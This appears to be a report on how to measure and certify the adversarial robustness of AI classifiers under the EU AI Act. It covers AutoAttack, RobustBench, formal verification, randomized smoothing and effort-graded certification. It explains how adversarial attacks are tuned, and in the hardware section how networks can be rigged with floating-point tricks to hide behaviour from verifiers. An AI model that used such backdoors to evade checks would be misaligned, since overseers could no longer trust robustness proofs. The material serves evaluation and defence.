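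Whoever runs the attack has to choose the step size, the number of steps, the starting point and the loss, and any of these choices can make the classifier look more robust than it is. For example, if the attack may change a value by up to 8, forty steps of 0.1 change it by at most 4, which leaves half the budget unused. Steps of 16 can only move the value from one end of the allowed range to the other.

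The loss causes a less obvious problem. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2 for "suspicious" and 0 for "harmless" give "suspicious" a probability of about 88%. If the provider multiplies all scores by 100, every classification stays the same, but this probability gets so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 100%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

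In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) divided a published classifier's scores by a constant. This changed none of the classifier's answers but made PGD far more effective against it. A provider could therefore defeat a badly specified reference attack, perhaps unintentionally, by multiplying its model's scores by a constant.

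### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody would have to choose such settings. It starts with Auto-PGD, a new version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The first step is twice the budget, or 16 brightness units in the mole example, so the attack can explore the whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best photograph found so far.

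They also introduced a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) ÷ (z₁ − z₃)

z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes. The denominator uses the highest and third-highest scores of all classes. If the provider multiplies every score by 100, the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor and the loss stays the same. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six hand-set versions of PGD on 43 classifiers. With the DLR loss, average robust accuracy was 50.47% under the best hand-set version and 48.53% under Auto-PGD.

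AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss tries to produce any wrong answer.
- Auto-PGD with a variant of the DLR loss aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that the classifier scores highest.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, instead of the worst answer within the budget. It also aims at nine classes in turn.
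- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the classifier's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per photograph, so a missing gradient does not stop it.

Each run of the three gradient-based attacks has 100 steps. A photograph counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining the attacks matters because each one misses failures that others find. On at least one classifier, robust accuracy was 89 points higher under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss than under the best of the other attacks. The largest such gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for the DLR version of Auto-PGD.

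Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 classifiers from published papers. In 48 cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and in 13 of these the difference exceeded 10 points. In the remaining case it came within 0.03 points of an attack that needed far more computation. This is good evidence that a fixed program can replace expert tuning for many classifiers. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test that any new defence should have to pass, not as the ultimate attack.

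*VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely accepted, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks. Within the research community, AutoAttack therefore comes fairly close to meeting CCQM's criteria for a method-defined quantity, although common use among researchers is not an international agreement.

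However, a standard could not adopt it unchanged. The mole classifier has only two classes, so it lacks the third-highest score that the DLR loss requires and the nine wrong classes that the attack targets. A committee would need to define a variant for such classifiers and show that it works as well as the original.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is an example of a fixed attack in regular use. Its best-known table uses CIFAR-10, a public set of colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The image size (32 by 32 pixels) and the budget (8/255) are the same as in the mole example. Anyone who submits a classifier must supply a public paper and normally the trained model, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack independently. They mark results as unverified if they have not received the model.

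Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that meet three conditions. The gradient must generally be non-zero, which rules out classifiers such as those that first round their inputs to a few coarse levels. The same photograph must always produce the same answer, so a classifier may not add random noise. And the classifier may not solve an optimisation problem each time it answers, because computing the gradient then becomes difficult or takes a lot of computing power. In their experience, defences that break these rules often make the attack harder to run without making the classifier more robust.

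Article 15 has no such entry conditions, so a high-risk system that adds random noise would still need some form of test. Supporters can point out that providers of unusual systems may show conformity by other means. A standard could also include a separate procedure for these systems. For randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient calculations per step and ran the test five times. The results had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.85 points.

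The figures have improved a good deal since the launch:

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | At launch, October 2020 | Latest table |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the leader | 59.53% | 73.71% |
| The leader's accuracy on unaltered photographs | 89.69% | 93.68% |
| Robust classifiers listed | 34 | 98 |

According to RobustBench, the current leader was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. The classifier that led at launch now ranks 36th. An undefended classifier correctly classifies 94.78% of the unaltered photographs and none of the attacked ones. Progress seems to have slowed, at least on this table. The leading classifier dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. All 98 classifiers that *VanillaBench* counts in the table date from 2024 or earlier. This may mean that defences have stopped improving, or only that researchers have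 stopped submitting them.

The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated with any attack. For 82 of the 98 classifiers, this figure equals the AutoAttack result, and for another 12 it is lower by less than half a point. That supports the view, though in some cases it may only mean that nobody has tried very hard to find a stronger attack. The remaining four include the second-place classifier, which would rank first by AutoAttack alone but drops from 75.28% to 73.10%.

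AutoAttack can warn of some of these cases. It flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient-based attacks. A conformity test could treat a flagged result as "no verdict" and require further testing instead of passing the product.

Repeated runs of the test give nearly the same score. Croce and colleagues tested four classifiers with four different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. One CIFAR-10 classifier scored 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points, or one to two photographs out of 10,000. The test took just under 12 hours on a single graphics processor, which is modest by the standards of product testing.

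Software matters slightly more. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, using different versions of two common software packages changed the accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 points. The maintainers suspect small differences in how the packages resize images, so they prescribed exact version numbers. A standard would have to do the same, and someone would have to keep the old versions running for as long as authorities might retest a product.

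### An uncertainty for 63%

Suppose that a laboratory runs a fixed attack on 1,000 photographs and the classifier still gets 630 right. If the photographs are a random sample of those the classifier will meet in use, the standard uncertainty is:

u = √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

The expanded uncertainty is twice that, so the laboratory would report 63% ± 3 points. Testing four times as many photographs would halve the uncertainty. If the limit were 60% and the guard band were as wide as the expanded uncertainty, a classifier would need 631 correct answers to pass, and this one would be one short.

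If the standard defines the measurand as the share of these particular 1,000 photographs, there is no sampling uncertainty, because the laboratory has tested all of them, and two laboratories should get almost identical results. But providers could train their classifiers on a fixed public set, and the score would soon be little evidence of how they handle other photographs. A test body could prevent this by drawing new photographs each time, which would bring back the sampling uncertainty. The results of two laboratories with separate samples of 1,000 should then differ by up to about 4.3 points in 95% of cases, even if both run the attack identically.

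Any report of robust accuracy also has to state the perturbation budget. One classifier that Croce and Hein tested had a robust accuracy of 42.55% at a budget of 4/255 but only 6.36% at 8/255. The results differ because they measure robustness to perturbations of different maximum sizes, not because of a measurement error.

Even with the attack and the budget fixed, the 1.5 points leave out several things:

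- A stronger attack may exist. For the classifier in 16th place on RobustBench, AutoAttack gives 71.28%, but the best known attack gives 64.20%. The gap is more than four times the sampling uncertainty.
- Laboratories may depart from the method. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test photographs and left out FAB, and its results came out about half a point above the leaderboard's.
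- The photographs may not be independent. If the 1,000 pictures show 200 patients five times each, and all five pictures of a patient always pass or fail together, the uncertainty grows to 3.4 points.
- They may also be unrepresentative. If they all come from one clinic's camera, taking more of them there does not show how the classifier performs elsewhere.
- Doctors may have mislabelled some of the moles.
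- The test covers the classifier alone, while Article 15 applies to the whole system.

For a method-defined measurand, the possibility of a stronger attack does not count as uncertainty. The other items remain relevant, but a laboratory can at least investigate them with ordinary methods.

### The standards so far

The draft international standard that deals most directly with such tests, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, leaves nearly all of this open. It covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO (2025) circulated it in a version dated 8 December 2025. ISO lists it as under development, with voting on the draft closed, and ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a page from the Serbian standards institute, dates that stage to 28 April 2026.

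Under the draft, the organisation doing the assessment must choose its own threshold in advance, taking account of the task, the context and good practice, and justify the choice in its documentation. One method measures how far performance drops under difficult conditions, and the system "shall be considered robust" if the drop is smaller than the threshold. This is simple acceptance, with no allowance for uncertainty. The draft does restrict two more theoretical methods to comparing models, and does not accept them for absolute assessment.

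The two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness proposes using the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under a fixed maximum change. For the attack, it names PGD, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (essentially PGD with a single step) and a technique from interpretability research, followed by "etc". It doesn't specify a step size, number of steps, loss or budget.

Croce and Hein's results show how much the outcome can depend on which attack a laboratory chooses. One classifier in their study correctly labelled 89.98% of unaltered photographs. Its accuracy fell to 64.42% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and to 37.29% under the DLR version. Both attacks are forms of PGD, so both fit the draft. If the provider had set a maximum drop of 30 points, the classifier would pass under the first attack, with a drop of about 26 points, and fail under the second, with a drop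 of about 53. Two laboratories could therefore follow the draft faithfully and reach opposite verdicts, even though it gives them a vocabulary and a process for documenting their choices.

IEEE 3129, published in 2023 by the engineering association IEEE, is narrower and covers services that use AI to recognise images. It contains test specifications and indicators for common corruption, such as noise or blur, and for adversarial attacks. A reference method is easier to write for one type of product, because the committee does not have to find one attack that suits photographs, speech and credit records. But like the ISO series, IEEE 3129 does not on its own give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

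China has gone further in setting pass marks. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, covers the security of generative AI services such as chatbots. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

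These pass rates measure the content of answers rather than resistance to altered inputs, so they do not measure adversarial robustness in the sense of Article 15. They do show that a national standard can set numerical limits for AI. If an assessor samples 1,000 questions, a result of 90% has a standard uncertainty of about 0.9 points, which is small enough for a workable test. However, the standard does not fix the set of questions. Each provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000, so two chatbots that both score 92% may have answered questions of very different difficulty.

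## The view that only a mathematical proof can carry legal weight

A better attack can overturn any robustness result obtained by running attacks. A robustness proof avoids this problem because it guarantees mathematically that no allowed change to a given input alters the output. Suppose a provider proves that its mole classifier answers "suspicious" for a particular photograph even if someone changes the brightness values by up to 8. The proof covers every combination of changes within that limit, including those nobody has tried, so an attack invented years later cannot change the answer without exceeding the limit.

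Supporters argue that a legal requirement needs this kind of permanence. Suppose the provider has proofs for 450 of the 1,000 test photographs. An authority's laboratory could run any attack within the budget, and robust accuracy should never fall below 45%. If the laboratory reported 41%, the testing must have gone wrong. A fixed reference attack also settles such disputes, but only by excluding stronger attacks from the test.

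Each proof applies to a single input, so it does not directly cover the next patient's mole. The summary figure is proved accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a proof. Like robust accuracy, it is subject to sampling uncertainty.

Most supporters hold a milder version of this view. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call formal guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical applications. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, warn that models that look robust in current tests may still be vulnerable to more sophisticated future attacks. By 2019, stronger attackers had already broken most defences that came without a proof, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

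The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats mathematical proof as promising evidence but has not made it a condition of approval. *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a project that EASA completed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in 2023. It concludes that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, can help to meet some of the agency's certification objectives for machine learning, including stability and robustness. The partners tried these methods on a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, which airlines would use to plan maintenance on the ground. The report recommends no specific method and says that the tools need further development. EASA planned to use the results in MLEAP, a research project it had launched in 2022, which also investigated robustness guarantees. MLEAP's findings support the agency's rulemaking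 on AI.

Proofs suit aviation partly because some of its networks are small. One standard test problem for verification tools is a set of 45 networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons, whereas the mole classifier has 3,072 inputs.

### How a verifier finds a proof

A verifier is a program that searches for robustness proofs. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons and a score:

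h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.75

The answer is "suspicious" if the score is above zero. When both inputs are 0.5, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the score is 0.25. The perturbation budget is 0.1, so an attacker can set each input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of each quantity in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest score consistent with these ranges is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15, which is below zero, so the method finds no proof. But no attacker could reach that score, because h₁ is 0.8 only if both inputs are 0.4, and h₂ is 0.2 only if x₁ is 0.6. The method includes this impossible combination because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same inputs.

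Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence. It replaces the bend in h₂ with a straight line that is never below it. For a difference z between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Therefore:

score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 − 0.75 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals −0.05. This is closer, but still not a proof.

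Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is no larger than x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ is larger, h₂ is x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05. The two cases cover every allowed input, so no attack within the budget can change the answer. If the constant in the score were 0.85, the lowest score would be −0.05, and the inputs 0.4 and 0.4 would be a real adversarial example.

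A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. Interval bound propagation is sound but not complete, as the example shows. Splitting into cases can make a verifier complete, but each neuron that may switch on or off can double the number of cases, so 40 such neurons could produce about a trillion. Verifiers rule out many cases early, but no known method is fast for every network.

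Failing to find a proof is weak evidence against a product. A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit. An authority could withdraw a product based on counterexamples, but "no answer" may only mean that the verifier needed more time.

### Proofs by random noise

Randomised smoothing doesn't require analysing the network's internals, so it also works for large networks. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise when brightness is measured from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.25, a typical brightness value moves by about 64 units on the 0 to 255 scale, which is much more than the attacker's changes.

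An attacker who alters the photograph shifts this whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case. Suppose that the classifier would call a share p of all possible noisy copies "suspicious". After an alteration of size d, the share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Suspicious" keeps its majority as long as d is smaller than:

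R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The size d is a Euclidean distance: square every change, add the squares and take the root.

The laboratory cannot test every possible noisy copy, so it replaces p with a lower confidence bound. Suppose it wants 99.9% confidence and classifies 100,000 copies, all as "suspicious". The bound is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, because with any smaller p this result would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.81, so R is 0.25 × 3.81, or about 0.95. If only 99% of the copies were classified as "suspicious", R would be about 0.57, and with 80% it would be about 0.21.

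This guarantee has a stated error probability, as metrology requires. The chance that the procedure gives a false guarantee for any one photograph is at most 0.1%, so a laboratory that tests 1,000 photographs should expect at most one false guarantee. If that is too many, the laboratory can lower the error probability to one in a million, which reduces the radius for a unanimous vote only from 0.95 to 0.91. It can also save time by using fewer copies. With 10,000 copies, the default in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), a unanimous vote at 99.9% confidence gives a radius of about 0.80.

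The radius is small, though. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of the mole photograph, a distance of 0.95 allows each to change by about 4.4 brightness units. Even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.25 therefore does not cover the usual budget of 8 units per value, which adds up to a distance of 1.74. Doubling the noise would raise the maximum radius to 1.91, but the classifier would have to recognise moles through twice as much noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers correctly classified 67% of unaltered photographs at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. ImageNet photographs are also larger, so a distance of 1, spread evenly, allows each value to change by less than one brightness unit. However, the same distance also allows an attacker to change a single value by 255 units, so the guarantee is not trivial.

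The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, which the provider would have to sell in place of the original. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a result for an ImageNet photograph. At that speed, 1,000 photographs take about 31 hours, which a test laboratory could manage. In everyday use, the system can work with fewer copies. With 100, it answered in 0.15 seconds but declined to answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. A change slightly smaller than R may force the system to abstain, which an attacker can exploit. Abstaining may be acceptable for the mole classifier if a doctor then looks at the picture.

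Model size is less of a problem. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* combines a noise-removing model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million.

### What verifiers can prove today

Verifiers that analyze a network's internals compete each year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 participating teams. The 2026 results list 13 tools. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound, as in the example above, and runs on graphics processors. In the main track, it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182.

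The competition also shows that a verifier's result is not enough on its own. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for 8 of the 13 tools. The winner had one and the fourth-placed tool had 94. As a long-term goal, they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check step by step. A court or a market surveillance authority would then need to trust only the checker. The competition also includes artificial problems with known answers, some of which hide counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. An accreditation body could use such problems to check a laboratory's verifier before the laboratory tests any product.

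One of the 2026 benchmarks gives current figures for classifiers trained to make their robustness easy to prove, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. The table shows the classifier with the highest proved accuracy for each budget. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Photographs and budget | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Proved accuracy | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
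|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A faster computer or a better verifier might settle some of the cases left undecided, so two laboratories can correctly report different proved accuracies for the same classifier. A standard would have to specify the verifier and the time limit, much as it would specify a reference attack. But more computing time can only raise the provider's proved accuracy, whereas a stronger attack can only lower the accuracy measured under attack.

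These figures are far below the best results under attack. At a budget of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* gets 75.28% of the photographs right under AutoAttack. The strongest known attack lowers that to 73.10%, about twice the proved 35.49%. The 73.10% could still be correct, but nobody can prove it. If the law required 50% proved accuracy at this budget, no classifier in this benchmark would pass.

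The loss of ordinary accuracy is a more serious objection. *VanillaBench* reports that the best undefended classifier scores 99.5% on the unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. On the same photographs, the classifier that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack is about 6 points less accurate, and the one with a proved accuracy of 35.49% is about 42 points less accurate. A provider that built its mole classifier to have a proved guarantee could sell a device that misses many more suspicious moles in everyday use, in order to protect against attacks that may be rare. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as resistance to attack, so requiring a proof could make the accuracy requirement harder to meet.

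Another approach is to design the network so that proofs take little computation. If a network has Lipschitz constant K, moving the input by a distance d changes its score by at most K × d. If a mole has a score of 0.9 and K is 1, no change smaller than 0.9 can flip the answer. For ordinary networks, the available estimates of K are usually too high to be useful because they multiply across layers. Ten layers that can each double a change give K = 1,024, which shrinks the guaranteed distance to less than 0.001. Hu and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters in which no layer can enlarge a change. At a distance of 1, they raised proved accuracy by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz models. This weakens the objection that proofs only work for small models, but a provider has to choose such a design from the start.

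### Proofs and real hardware

The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 24029-2, was published in 2023. Its scope covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. An assessment under the standard requires a description of the system's operating domain and of the likely changes to its inputs. The scope describes a methodology and mentions no pass mark. CEN/CENELEC's catalogue entry for an identical European version, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, lists the end of a review in January 2023 as the latest step.

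The standard also covers moving a finished network to different hardware, which may use less precise numbers or add them in a different order. In its draft of part 3, ISO refers to part 2 for details of these changes and recommends statistical tests to check that the network is still within its thresholds.

Such changes can invalidate a proof because most verifiers analyze a network that calculates with exact numbers, while real products round. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The 64-bit format gives the correct result, 1. A computer that subtracts before adding the 1 gets the correct result in both formats, so the order of operations also matters.

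Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack on verifiers. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added neurons that calculate such sums and change the network's answers when the result reveals a particular format or order of calculation. One version got 98.11% of the test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another got 0.11% right when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at once, on the same graphics processor with the same software. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the hidden behaviours. A laboratory that tests photographs in batches could also miss such behaviours.

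A provider would have to plant such behaviour deliberately or buy a model from someone who had done so. The second possibility is a form of model poisoning, which Article 15 lists as a threat.

The problem seems much smaller for honestly trained networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested an earlier verifier that calculates exactly and whose code has been proved correct. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false proofs only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none among the test images at the usual budgets. Murray then added large constants to the networks, chosen to cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors when the networks run. The altered digit classifier still got 98.33% of images right, and the verifier still issued proofs for 9,549 of 10,000, of which at least 24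 were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 7.9% of the proofs were false.

Murray's repair works like a guard band. The program calculates the largest possible effect of rounding and issues a proof only if the classifier's margin exceeds the usual requirement by at least that much. With 32-bit arithmetic, proved accuracy fell from 95.40% to 95.31% on the digits, but from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10. With 64-bit arithmetic, the repair did not reduce proved accuracy. The program correctly issued no proofs for the sabotaged networks.

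The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, so a product could run it on every photograph it receives. If the check finds a proof for an altered photograph, the original must have the same classification, as long as the attacker stayed within the budget. The mole classifier could refer every photograph without a proof to a doctor.

This repair covers only simple, fully connected networks and assumes standard rounding rules, which some hardware does not follow. Szász and colleagues expect any verifier that is sound in practice to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software. A product that always calculates in the same order would help, but the verifier would have to follow that order exactly. Another option is to verify the program code instead of the ideal network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests this on 912 pieces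 of code, but Murray notes that such tools still work only on small networks.

A legal standard could handle much of this by tying each proof to a named processor, software version, number format and batch size. A provider that moved its classifier to a new chip would then need a new proof. The organisers of VNN-COMP already do something similar for counterexamples. They recalculate each one with a fixed software version, and if it changes the answer only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they do not count it against a tool that reported a proof.

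### Text and tables

A proof of robustness needs a limit on how much the input may change, and nobody has a satisfactory way to define that limit for text. Counting changed letters or words does not separate harmless changes from important ones, because adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning.

Researchers usually work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a sentence. The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP starts with questions that people might ask a chatbot, such as whether it is human. Its designers generated variants with the same meaning, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But an attacker can write a paraphrase whose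 embedding falls outside the box, and the proof does not cover the much larger model that produces the embeddings.

Proofs for language models themselves are at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines next-word predictions by GPT-2, which at 124 million parameters is tiny by current standards. At a distance of 0.002, the method verified 40% of cases. With a smaller safety factor it verified 54%, but some results were wrong. The larger factor removed the errors in the cases tested, but this experimental support falls short of the guarantee a proof would provide.

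Tables of numbers are much easier, because a standard can limit how much each entry may change. Murray's program checked a test set of 500,000 records from particle physics and found proofs for about 82.5% of them before allowing for rounding. A credit-scoring network that reads income, debts and payment history could be tested similarly. A program that ranks job applicants by their CVs could not be tested this way, at least until someone finds a way to measure how much one CV differs from another.

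## The view that the attacker's effort should be graded

Grading the attacker's effort avoids the problem with CVs, because a test team doesn't have to measure how far an altered CV is from the original. The team tries to get an unqualified applicant into the top ten and records the time, skills, information and equipment this takes. This measures the effort needed for a successful attack, whereas robust accuracy measures how often a particular attack fails.

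Supporters can point to safes and bank cards, which criminals have attacked for decades. A burglar with enough time can open any safe, and a well-equipped laboratory may be able to extract the secrets from a bank card, so certification schemes for both products grade how much effort an attack takes. This fits Article 15, which requires a proportionate level of resistance. A regulator could require that attacks on a border-control system take far more effort than attacks on a program that sorts job applications.

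The EU already accepts such grades as evidence of security. EUCC, a certification scheme for IT products under the Cybersecurity Act, uses them for smart cards. A certificate for a chip would not cover adversarial examples, but a scheme for AI could grade the attacker's effort in the same way. Its certificates could then count towards compliance with Article 15 under Article 42(2) of the AI Act.

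### Safes

EN 1143-1 is the European standard for burglary resistance in safes. The figures below come from the 2012 edition, as reproduced in Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014). CEN's *Secure storage units* (2019) has replaced that edition but still includes an attack with tools and a calculation of resistance values.

A test team studies the manufacturer's drawings, picks the tools and the plan that it expects to work best, and breaks in. A timekeeper runs the clock while a tool is touching the safe. The team has partial access when a block about as wide as a hand fits through the hole, and complete access when a block 35 centimetres across fits or the door opens far enough. It then calculates the resistance value in resistance units:

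V = (t × c) + B

Here t is the total working time in minutes. The tool coefficient, c, runs from 5 units per minute for small hand tools to 15 for the heaviest tools that the team may use on a safe. It reflects noise, smoke and anything else that could get a burglar caught. B is the sum of the tools' basic values, which reflect how hard each tool is to obtain, carry and use.

Suppose the team drills for eight minutes and then works with a long crowbar for four. The drill has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. The team wears out four drill bits worth 3 units each, and the crowbar adds 7. The formula applies the highest coefficient to the whole working time, so complete access takes (12 × 10) + 25 + 12 + 7 = 164 units. In a separate attack, the team drills a hand-sized hole in six minutes with three bits, which gives 60 + 25 + 9 = 94 units. The safe reaches grade III:

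| Grade | Minimum for partial access | Minimum for complete access |
|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 50 |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
| IV | 120 | 180 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 |

Suppose another team gets complete access in 20 minutes with a small hand saw and five blades. This attack is slower, but it scores only (20 × 5) + 5 = 105 units because a burglar could do it quietly. The safe would drop to grade II.

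Customers can match the grade to what they keep in the safe. Wertheim, a manufacturer, says that private owners can insure the contents of a grade I safe for up to about €65,000.

The safe industry has also tried the equivalent of a fixed reference attack. Under EN 356, a standard for security glass, a machine hits the glass with an axe 30 times for one class and 50 for the next. ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), an industry association's comparison of more than 50 standards, finds that different laboratories usually get the same result from such machines. But a machine can't react to the product as a skilled burglar does, and no machine test has become the standard for a complete product. ESSA considers effort-based tests the closest to reality, and reports that most countries writing completely new standards in the last 40 years chose them.

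### Smart cards

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, and EUCC is based on it. For smart cards, laboratories rate each successful attack with points, and the total is called the attack potential. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, contains the rating tables.

The laboratory rates the attack twice. The points for identification cover developing the attack and showing that it works. The attacker is then assumed to write step-by-step instructions, and the points for exploitation cover what someone else needs to repeat the attack on another card.

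Take an invented example in which an attacker uses a laser to make a chip skip its PIN check:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Number of cards | 10 to 29: 1 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
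| Total | 14 | 10 |

The total is 24 points. A total below 16 gets no rating, 16 to 20 counts as Basic, 21 to 24 as Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 as Moderate, and 31 or more as High. If no working attack scores lower, the card resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, and one more point would have raised the rating to Moderate.

A sixth factor covers special samples, such as cards with some defences switched off. These can save the laboratory months of work, but a real attacker would struggle to get them. The laboratory therefore adds up to 9 points for using them, estimates the total for the same attack without them, and normally takes the lower of the two. A laboratory testing an AI system could treat access to the model's parameters the same way, using them to find weaknesses quickly and then estimating how much effort an attacker would need without them.

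ENISA defines the levels in some detail because two laboratories could otherwise disagree about who counts as an expert. An expert can, for example, turn a newly published paper into a working attack, while a proficient attacker follows existing procedures. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, and equipment costing up to €200,000 is specialised. Testing a new chip should take about three person-months.

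Laboratories also work from a shared catalogue of attacks, which chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies compiled. Every evaluation must consider at least these attacks. The published catalogue gives only outlines, and the certification bodies provide details and sample ratings. When a laboratory invents a new method, its development time counts towards the rating only until a date that the certification body sets and EUCC harmonises. Developers can challenge a rating before certification, and the certification body decides if the parties can't agree. According to a presentation at CARDIS (2012), a smart-card conference, laboratories must also qualify for each type of product and keep up with the state of the art.

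### Fake fingers and faces

The certification of face and fingerprint recognition is probably the closest existing example of grading attacks on AI, since many of these systems use machine learning. Attackers try to fool them with printed photographs, masks or silicone fingers, known as presentation attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a system detects these attacks.

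Laboratories report results separately for each "species", meaning fakes made by the same method. The main figure is how often the system accepts a fake of that species as the real person. Separate figures matter because attackers can choose which kind of fake to use. If a system accepts none of 100 paper photographs and 30 of 100 silicone masks, the average is 15%, but an attacker who chooses a mask will succeed 30% of the time.

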